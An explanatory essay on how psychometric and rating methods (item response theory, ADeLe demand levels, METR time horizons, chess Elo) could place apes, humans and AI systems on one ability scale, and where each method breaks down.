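In psychometrics, a question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. A reasoning problem that uses the word "regatta" may be harder for pupils who have never heard of a boat race, even if they reason as well as the others. To find such questions, testers match people from both groups who did equally well on the rest of the test and compare their results on the suspect question.

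The difference between people and AI models is far larger than in this example. Three volunteers got nearly everything right on VPCT, which leading models did poorly on for years. Crowd workers scored 35 percent on MMLU, a wide-ranging exam, and highly educated people from other fields scored 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25 percent. People would look far ahead of models if we used VPCT to connect the two groups, but most would look far behind if we used GPQA Diamond.

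To put two populations on one scale, testers need linking items, which are questions that both groups answer and that work the same way for both. Without enough of them, even two scales for AI models may not be comparable. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added many internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, few results connect the internal data with the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

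The usual remedy is to drop the questions that work differently for the groups being compared. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this, but all eight benchmarks it dropped favoured people, so removing them lowered people's scores relative to AI's. The lab limits its conclusions to technical and scientific tasks, where this is defensible. For a comparison of intelligence in general, one could just as well drop the science benchmarks that favour AI.

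Some questions misfit simply because they are faulty. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, a team led by Truong searched nine benchmarks for questions that strong models got wrong unusually often compared with weak ones. Human experts checked the 50 most suspicious and found that in the best case 42 were faulty, for instance because the answer key was wrong. A tester therefore has to read a misfitting question before deciding whether it is broken, unfair to one group or a sign of a second ability.

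Statistics can reveal only questions that are unusually hard for a group compared with the other questions. If a strange experimenter or a lack of hunger makes every task 2 units harder for apes, the results are the same as if apes had 2 units less ability. The contextual variables that worried Bitterman and Macphail can therefore change the ability score without being detected.

### What it would take to add apes

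Nobody has put apes on such a scale, but results from the Primate Cognition Test Battery give an idea of what would happen. If the Rasch model fitted chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children, the children's lead in Rasch units would be roughly the same on every task. The table converts some of the percentages from Herrmann's study into these units. The conversion is rough because it treats each group as one test-taker and ignores guessing.

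| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Children's lead in Rasch units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 1.3 |
| Choosing the larger amount | 71% | 66% | 0.2 |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | −0.6 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | −2.3 |

Whether the children or the chimpanzees score higher changes from task to task, which violates the first condition of conjoint measurement. A single scale would have to average over these differences, and depending on the choice of linking items, it could place the children anywhere from 4 units above the chimpanzees to 2.3 units below. Several axes would describe the data better, but they would give several gaps between apes and humans instead of one.

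Researchers would have to link apes to adults through children of successive ages. Some of the links exist already. Apes and toddlers have taken the same test battery, and language models share the LEVANTE-bench tasks with children from the age of 5 and many benchmarks with adults. Researchers would still have to test children between two and a half and five on tasks from both ends of that age range, and give older children and adults the same harder tasks. Each link would add error. With four links, each with an independent error of 0.5 units, the distance from ape to adult would have an error of about 1 unit.

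Mixing test-takers would also cause problems, because the abilities of apes, people and AI models would form separate groups with little between them, far from a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods on test results simulated under 18,000 conditions, using question difficulties and spreads of ability from six well-known language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

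### When a test-taker solves everything

A superintelligence might get every question right, and the Rasch model would then have no finite estimate of its ability. Suppose it solves ten questions of difficulty 0. A test-taker with an ability of 3 would do this 62 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for an ability of 5 and 99 percent for an ability of 7. Every increase in ability makes the perfect result more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. An ape that failed every question would have an estimate of minus infinity.

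Bayesian methods avoid infinite scores by starting from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the answers about how abilities are spread. The result then depends heavily on the prior. For the same ten right answers, a machine's most probable ability is 1.6 if the prior is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 3.3 if the standard deviation is 3.

Epoch AI uses a very wide prior and caps scores at 99.9 percent. Taken alone, a 99.9 percent score on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a cap of 99 percent, the gap would be about 22 points. But a perfect test-taker would not get a score on the index, because it includes only models with at least four results between 10 and 90 percent. The same rule would exclude an ape that scored close to zero on every benchmark.

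Harder benchmarks would help, but their difficulty is uncertain while almost every model fails them. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A superintelligence would have a reliable place on the scale only after someone wrote questions it sometimes gets wrong and other test-takers solved enough of them to show how hard they are.

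## Scales anchored in how rare an ability is among humans

Item response models can estimate a question's difficulty only after enough test-takers have tried it, and the estimate depends on who they were. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates difficulty by examining the question itself. The levels are meant to reflect how few people could answer such a question, so a machine's score would show how rare its ability is among humans.

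### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, or guidelines for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to read and answer, which they call volume. Each rubric runs from level 0, where a question doesn't need the ability, to level 5 and above, and gives three sample questions for each level.

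In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must work out where Sally will look for the marble. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of the questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

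A system's ability is the level at which it gets half of the questions right. For each level, the researchers keep only the questions that make no higher demand on any other ability, because otherwise a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions. Adding new models to the comparison does not change this number, but it can change a factor score.

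The method still works poorly for a system that solves every question. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to each curve, with a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half the total weight. If a superintelligence solved every question up to level 5, a steep curve would fit equally well wherever it fell between levels 5 and 20.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Comparing a system's abilities with a question's demands roughly predicts whether the system will answer correctly. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is below the level the question demands.

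To make more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the demand levels of questions the model had already answered. They compared these predictors with a predictor based on numerical summaries of the words in each question and with a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

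| What the predictor had not seen | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks is good evidence that the rubrics capture something general about what is hard for language models, but it is no evidence that the levels are equally spaced. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort questions by whether each demand is above or below some threshold. Stretching the scale without changing the order of the levels would therefore barely change its predictions.

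The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, still offered the first version of the question set in May 2026.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026), with new rubrics for 18 abilities. They dropped two because their AI raters disagreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one ability often required others too. On average, six models from Google and OpenAI were strongest at factual memory and weakest at object permanence. None of the 19,535 questions reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities.

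Prunty and colleagues thought of level 1 as a demand most adults could meet and level 5 as one only a small minority could, but they "make no claim" that the levels match fixed shares of the population.

### Estimating how many people would succeed

Zhou and colleagues first used a rule of thumb to link each level to the share of people who could reach it. They roughly matched the five levels of knowledge to elementary school, middle school, high school, university and graduate study. They used education statistics to judge that about one person in 10 could answer a typical question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on. They then extended this rule to all 18 scales.

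Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to calibrate the levels against the whole world population. If p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, its level is:

level = −log₁₀(p)

A question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. With each level up, a tenth as many people can answer. This formula puts every question one level lower than the original rule of thumb does, but the distances between questions are the same.

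Nobody has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how such a sample would score. The researchers started with questions that people had answered in school tests, reasoning tests and a British health study. In one school question, 15-year-olds had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 percent succeeded. The researchers gave the models this figure and a description of the pupils, and asked what share of all humans would succeed in 2025. The models had to allow for age, illness, access to schooling and forgotten schoolwork.

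Romero and colleagues checked this method on a problem with a known answer. They gave the models the success rate of one group, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the five models had average errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Using the group's own rate as the estimate would have given an error of about 7 points.

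On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the models' errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. Using the group's own rate gave an error of 0.13, and only two of the five models did slightly better. The models ranked questions fairly well for countries such as the United States and England. For another group, including Singapore, Finland and Egypt, their estimates had almost no correlation with the real results.

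Even the good result on ICAR does not validate estimates for the whole world. About three quarters of the people in its main sample lived in the United States, and the sample's average age was 26. Extrapolating from the women in such a sample to the whole sample is a much smaller step than extrapolating from the sample to eight billion people of all ages. When the models estimated rates for the whole world on TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' rates by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. Nobody knows the true rates, but these estimates can't all be close to them.

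An error of 3 percentage points also matters far more at the top of the scale. One person in 100 can answer a level 2 question, and one in a million can answer a level 6 question. These success rates differ by only about 1 percentage point, so a method accurate to within 3 points can't be used to distinguish the two levels.

### Unequal steps

Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated success rates with the levels the rubrics had assigned. If every level were ten times rarer than the one below, each ability would have a base of 10. The table shows the bases they found, and its last column shows how well a straight line fits the two sets of levels, with 1 as a perfect fit.

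| Ability or demand | Base | Drop in people who succeed, from level 1 to level 5 | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000,000-fold | 0.65 |
| Attention and search | 17 | 87,000-fold | 0.86 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 2,000-fold | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670-fold | 0.77 |
| Forming and learning concepts | 3.2 | 100-fold | 0.98 |
| Unusual questions | 3.0 | 80-fold | 0.12 |
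| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9-fold | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7-fold | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5-fold | 0.67 |

Romero and colleagues round the bases for comprehension and spatial reasoning to about 1. With a base of exactly 1, a higher level would be no rarer than a lower one. For understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, so higher levels appear more common than lower ones, probably because there were few questions at levels 3 and 4.

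These bases contradict the rule that one level means the same on every scale. Romero and colleagues propose to correct this by using a different base for each ability. Within one ability, this correction would not change the gap ratio if the line were straight, but it changes the result when we combine abilities. Suppose a machine leads a human by 1 level in volume and 3 in comprehension, while the human leads an ape by 3 levels in volume and 1 in comprehension. If the levels count equally, the gap ratio is 1. If we convert them to powers of ten, a level of volume counts about seven times as much as a level of comprehension, and the ratio falls to 0.45.

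The fitted lines also cast doubt on the claim that this is a ratio scale, which needs a true zero. A question at level 0 demands nothing, so everyone should succeed. But if we extend the lines down to level 0, the one for spatial reasoning predicts that fewer than 4 percent of people would succeed, and the one for volume predicts more successes than there are people. Converting rubric levels into rarity therefore requires adding a constant as well as multiplying, which makes this an interval scale at best.

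Another reason Zhou and colleagues give for calling it a ratio scale is that level 6 is meant to be twice as demanding as level 3, meaning that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. The curves they fit can't have this property. The logarithm is positive whenever a system succeeds more than half the time, and half of a positive number is still positive. If doubling the level only halved it, a system that usually solved questions at level 1 would also usually solve them at levels 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its success rate would never fall to the 50 percent that defines its ability.

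Prunty and colleagues use another ratio scale, on which each level is about 2.7 times as difficult as the one below. Compared with counting levels, this scale widens the upper gap relative to the lower one, as Lord's stretched scale does in the Rasch model.

### Where the people run out

With about eight billion people alive, the rarest possible human ability belongs to one person in eight billion, which is level 9.9 at base 10. No human success rate can define a higher level, because the share of people who succeed is zero, and zero has no logarithm. Counting everyone who has ever lived, very roughly 100 billion people, would raise the ceiling by only about one level.

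Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scale with a second set of rubrics, from level 5 to level 10 and above. Near level 10 and above, the levels would reflect what the rubrics' writers consider harder rather than what people can do. The highest level people can reach also depends on the base. If we use the fitted bases and ignore the added constants, that level is 6.6 for volume, 14 for knowledge and 49 for comprehension.

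Below the ceiling, rarity is a rank among people, as IQ is. The two scales space the same ranks differently.

| People who reach it | Level at base 10 | IQ at the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 119 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 146 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 164 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 9.9 | 195 |

The gap between people at levels 5 and 9.9 is 1.2 times as large as the gap between people at levels 1 and 5 when measured in levels, but only 0.7 times as large in IQ points.

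### An ape on a human scale

An ape could be placed on this scale if it took the same tests as people. Its level would depend on how many humans can do what it does, and almost all humans can do most of what apes do in experiments. The calibration includes babies and people with dementia, so a few humans would fail. Even if 5 percent of people fail a task that a chimpanzee can do, the task is only at level 0.02.

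The scale cannot go below level 0, because no more than 100 percent of people can succeed. It also places the average person, who can do what half of humanity can do, at only level 0.3. The gap between this person and an ape at level 0 is therefore 0.3 levels, however different their minds are. A superintelligence would be above level 9.9, so the gap ratio is at least 32. If we compare the ape with the best human in the world instead, the lower gap is 9.9 levels. The superintelligence would then have to be above level 19.8 for the upper gap to be larger, and no human results could show whether it was.

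An ape might score surprisingly high on some tasks. Chimpanzees have beaten people on certain memory tasks, and if only one person in 1,000 could match a chimpanzee, the chimpanzee would be at level 3 for that kind of memory.

We could also measure rarity among chimpanzees. With a few hundred thousand of them alive, the scale would end at about level 5.5. Most adult humans would be above that ceiling on many tasks, so the scale couldn't measure the gap between humans and apes on those tasks. Even on tasks that both species can do, the choice of species determines which parts of the range the scale stretches and which it compresses.

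### A score that stops at an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses humans as the standard, but it sets a level to reach instead of counting how many people reach it. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, and each contributes up to 10 percentage points.

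| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and producing sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

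The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026. The score shows clearly what GPT-5 lacked compared with a person, since a high mark in mathematics can't make up for a zero in storing memories. But GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model could be far better at mathematics without earning more points for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to define human-level AI, not the combined abilities of all educated people. An ape would get few or none of the 30 points for knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, though it might get some for storing memories, where both models got none. A well-educated adult and a superintelligence would both score 100, so the gap ratio would be 0 whatever the ape scored, compared with at least 32 for an average person on the rarity scale.

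## Time horizons: ability measured in hours of skilled human work

A scale based on how long tasks take a skilled person leaves more room above an educated adult, because tasks can take anywhere from a minute to months. METR, a research nonprofit, rates AI models this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

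### How METR finds a horizon

The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes people three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing stock trades takes eight hours.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer finishes in 4 hours and another in 9, the length is the square root of 4 × 9, or 6 hours. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

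P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50 percent.

Suppose a model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of 4-hour tasks. One hour is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of 4 hours, so it lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The curve therefore crosses 50 percent at one hour, which is the model's horizon. With natural logarithms, β is 1 in this example and the formula reduces to h / (h + t).

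| Length of task | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take skilled people, not how long the model works, so the model's speed does not affect it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's even chance of success is an average across one-hour tasks, and its chance on a particular task may be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

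GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and the best models reached about an hour by March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original study.

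### Hours or doublings

An hour is a familiar unit with a true zero, but the gap between two time horizons can be measured in either hours or doublings, and the choice can change which gap is larger. The rise from GPT-2's two seconds to 1 hour is just under an hour, or 10.8 doublings. The later rise from 1 hour to 27 hours is 26 hours, or 4.75 doublings. The later rise is therefore 26 times as large in hours but less than half as large in doublings.

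The success rates can't show whether ability should be measured in hours or in doublings, because the formula h / (h + t) has the form that Rasch used, and these two units correspond to the two spacings in Lord's objection.

Doublings of human time are a useful unit because each one should multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated the relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI from the data, without assuming it was a straight line. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes raised the difficulty much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both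 are tenfold increases.

Outside that range the line was close to straight. After rescaling, the models' abilities on Nguyen and Fithian's own Rasch-type scale also nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. This is good evidence that doublings of the time horizon are a reasonable unit of ability on these software tasks, except in the flat stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond the current maximum task length of about 30 hours, where a superintelligence would be.

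Outside software, the time a task takes people is a worse guide to how hard it is for AI. In METR's work on other fields, it only weakly predicted whether models could answer questions about videos. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of using a computer through its screen, found that 76 percent of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for AI agents, but so were 44 percent of the tasks that were easy for people. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some tasks would take people extremely long but AI very little time. For example, a pocket calculator would have an enormous time horizon on a test of only long multiplications.

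METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to fields such as self-driving, using less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Whose hours?

The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues used repairs to METR's own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Because this factor varies, it changes the distances between tasks. A constant factor of ten would multiply every horizon by ten and leave the gap ratio unchanged, in hours or in doublings. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because its contractors start with little knowledge of the project.

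Failed attempts create another problem. METR averages only the successful times, which leaves out an engineer who gives up after ten hours and would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for random errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. However, he could not check whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

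The gap ratio also needs a horizon for humans. To find a person's horizon, researchers would have to fit the same curve to that person's successes and failures. The length of the tasks that people have completed can overstate it. Suppose ten engineers try a task, two finish in eight hours and the others give up. METR's method makes it an eight-hour task, but a typical engineer has only a 20 percent chance of completing it and so probably has a horizon of less than eight hours. This is a concern because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks.

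A person's time horizon would depend on how long they could keep trying. METR asked its contractors to work as quickly as possible, and some might have finished the tasks they abandoned if they had had another month. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo avoided this problem by fixing the time in advance. He defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours, about 167, for the same task. This gives a clear standard for the AI, but the human level is then just the deadline the tester chooses.

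### Too few long tasks, and tasks that are hard to score

METR's original data had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Tasks that take days are even rarer, and their lengths are more often guesses because paying several experts to complete them is expensive. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

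The November report added longer tasks and some whose answers a program can't check. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They are also improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

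The difference may be very large in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He used the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, and estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from errors in the conversion or from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. But if the factor of 33 is even roughly right, the choice between benchmark tasks and office work changes a model's horizon by a larger factor than the progress from 1 hour to 27.

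### Estimating human time from AI results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the expense of timing people. They used the two-parameter item response model to estimate each task's difficulty from AI results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. They then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, using the METR tasks, whose human times they knew. The line fitted well (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty meant about 2.26 times as much human time. A task three units harder than a one-hour task should therefore take a person about 11.5 hours.

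Liu and colleagues checked the method on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human times. For 92.3 percent of the tasks they used, the estimate was between half and double the real time. These estimates were better than those Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. But they explained less than half of the variation in human times (R² = 0.45), and the check left out every challenge that no model had solved.

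Using these estimates, Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months and that the best model in their data had a horizon of about two hours. This support for METR's trend is only partly independent, contrary to their view, because they used METR's times to fit the line that converts difficulty into hours. The method also can't identify tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, since it would give those tasks long human times.

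### Apes and tasks nobody can finish

An ape would complete almost none of METR's tasks, which require reading and a computer, though it might pick the right file name a quarter of the time by guessing. Its horizon would be close to zero. Measured in hours, the gap between humans and apes would therefore be almost equal to the human horizon, and any superintelligence with more than twice that horizon would have a gap ratio above 1. If the gap is measured in doublings instead, it depends heavily on the ape's exact horizon and grows without limit as that horizon approaches zero.

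Tasks from ape research would not solve this. A human adult could presumably do most of the Primate Cognition Test Battery in seconds, so the time humans take would hardly distinguish the tasks that chimpanzees find easy from those they usually fail.

A single person's career lasts about 80,000 working hours, so the scale can go further only if it counts the work of teams. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. At 2,000 hours a year, 10,000 experts would work 200 million hours in total, although only 20,000 working hours would pass. The table shows how the gap ratio depends on these choices, using made-up horizons for apes and humans.

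| Ape | Human | Superintelligence | Gap ratio in hours | Gap ratio in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 hours | 200 million hours | 25 million | 1.7 |
| 1 microsecond | 8 hours | 200 million hours | 25 million | 0.7 |
| 1 second | 80,000 hours | 200 million hours | 2,500 | 0.4 |
| 1 second | 8 hours | 20,000 hours | 2,500 | 0.8 |

METR's rules make it doubtful that team hours belong on the scale. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A long task has to be a single piece of work with interdependent parts, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault. Extra people speed up such work less than they speed up a set of separate problems, so an hour of a team's work may not be equivalent to an hour of one person's work.

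A task that no person or team has ever finished has no human completion time. An expert could guess one, or someone could extend the BRIDGE line to tasks that only the strongest AI models solve. An estimate of a million years from that line would reflect how hard the task was for AI models, because no human would have completed it. Kwa and colleagues add that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. This would happen if its success rate stayed above 50 percent however long the tasks became, and the gap ratio would then be infinite for any finite human and ape horizons.

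## Chess ratings beyond the human range

Chess ratings, unlike time horizons, can extend beyond the human range, because programs too strong for any human can still play one another. Beginners, world champions and these programs, called engines, all have ratings in what looks like a single unit.

### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo designed the rating system for the United States Chess Federation, and FIDE, the international chess federation, later adopted it. The computer scientist Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces it to one idea: a given lead in rating corresponds to a given share of the points in a series of games, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. In the usual version, a player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating Q can expect this share:

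expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − Q)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 1/10), or about 91 percent. The odds are 10 to 1, meaning the stronger player is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of just under 76 percent, and a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1.

Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match that fits the example exactly. Tang, a grandmaster, scored 4 points against an early version of Leela, an engine based on a neural network. Leela scored 40, so it performed 400 rating points above him.

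Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose points when they score less. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's results in a set of games would have been exactly as expected. Chess players informally call anyone above 2200 a master, and FIDE requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. The human record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014.

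The Elo formula for chess ratings is the Rasch model from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. One Rasch unit equals about 174 rating points. Because the model is the same, Lord's objection to the spacing of Rasch scores also applies to chess ratings.

### Joining the human list to the engine list

Each rating list has an arbitrary zero, because adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. Two lists can be compared only through games between their members. Lichess, a free chess website, tells users that ratings can be used to compare skill only within one pool of players. Even FIDE's list may not be a single pool. In *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, an article promoting his book on the subject, Ghita argues that a rating of 2000 in Europe could be equivalent to 1700 in Asia.

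People and chess engines once played each other on equal terms often enough to link their rating lists. World champion Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the engine Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006. But these matches were short, and their results did not always agree with the engine lists. In 2001 the engine Rebel Century drew a four-game match with Loek van Wely, who was rated 2714. Two groups that test engines against each other, CCRL and CEGT, later rated the engine at 2543 and 2379.

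The two groups also space their ratings differently. Kaufman, a grandmaster who has helped develop engines, wrote in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* (2020) that the lists roughly agreed near 3500 but differed by 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He attributed the difference to the programs the groups used to calculate ratings.

Matches between top players and engines can no longer settle whether human and engine ratings are on the same scale. In May 2026, CCRL (2026) rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in blitz, or fast chess. If that rating were on the same scale as Carlsen's peak of 2882, Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 190 games against the engine. If the true gap were 300 points larger, he would score about one point in 1,060 games. A 100-game match would probably not distinguish these two cases, because a human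 score of zero or half a point would be unsurprising in either.

Weaker engines can still form a bridge by playing people online. Computer Chess Index (2026) uses such engines to connect its own ratings with those on Lichess, and gives a provisional conversion:

Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

At that rate, 1,000 points on the engine index correspond to only about 549 points on Lichess. *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* gives a similar example, the engine Zahak, which was rated 3270 on CCRL but only about 2400 in Lichess blitz. Subtracting a champion's rating on a human list from an engine's rating on an engine list can therefore mix two scales that differ in the size of a point as well as in where zero lies.

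The effect of the zero is easy to see in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), which covers two forms of chess with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18 has a rating of 4093 in one and 3829 in the other, but it leads Dragon 3.3 by 95 points in both. The games determine that lead, while the 264-point difference between Stockfish's two ratings is little indication of how well it plays.

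### Cycles, mismatches and draws

Rating each player with a single number also requires leads to add up. If Ada leads Ben by 100 points and Ben leads Cleo by 100, Ada should lead Cleo by 200. Games such as rock-paper-scissors break this rule completely, because each choice beats one alternative and loses to another. The strategy game StarCraft II has similar cycles, and Go programs that beat champions have lost to far weaker opponents that exploit a particular flaw.

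Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* with three imaginary players. Suppose the first player beats each of the others in 55 percent of games, and the second beats the third in 95 percent. The first player is the favourite against both opponents. But if all three play each other equally often, the second player scores more points overall by beating the third so often, and gets an Elo rating about 77 points above the first player's.

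Chess fits the formula's assumptions better than StarCraft II does, but the choice of opponents still affects an engine's rating. Leela took 52.6 percent of the points in a long match with Stockfish 17.1, which alone would put it 18 rating points ahead. In *Further testing Leela-0.32*, Schröder considered it unfair to rank the engines on that result alone and planned 27,000 more games between Leela and other leading engines.

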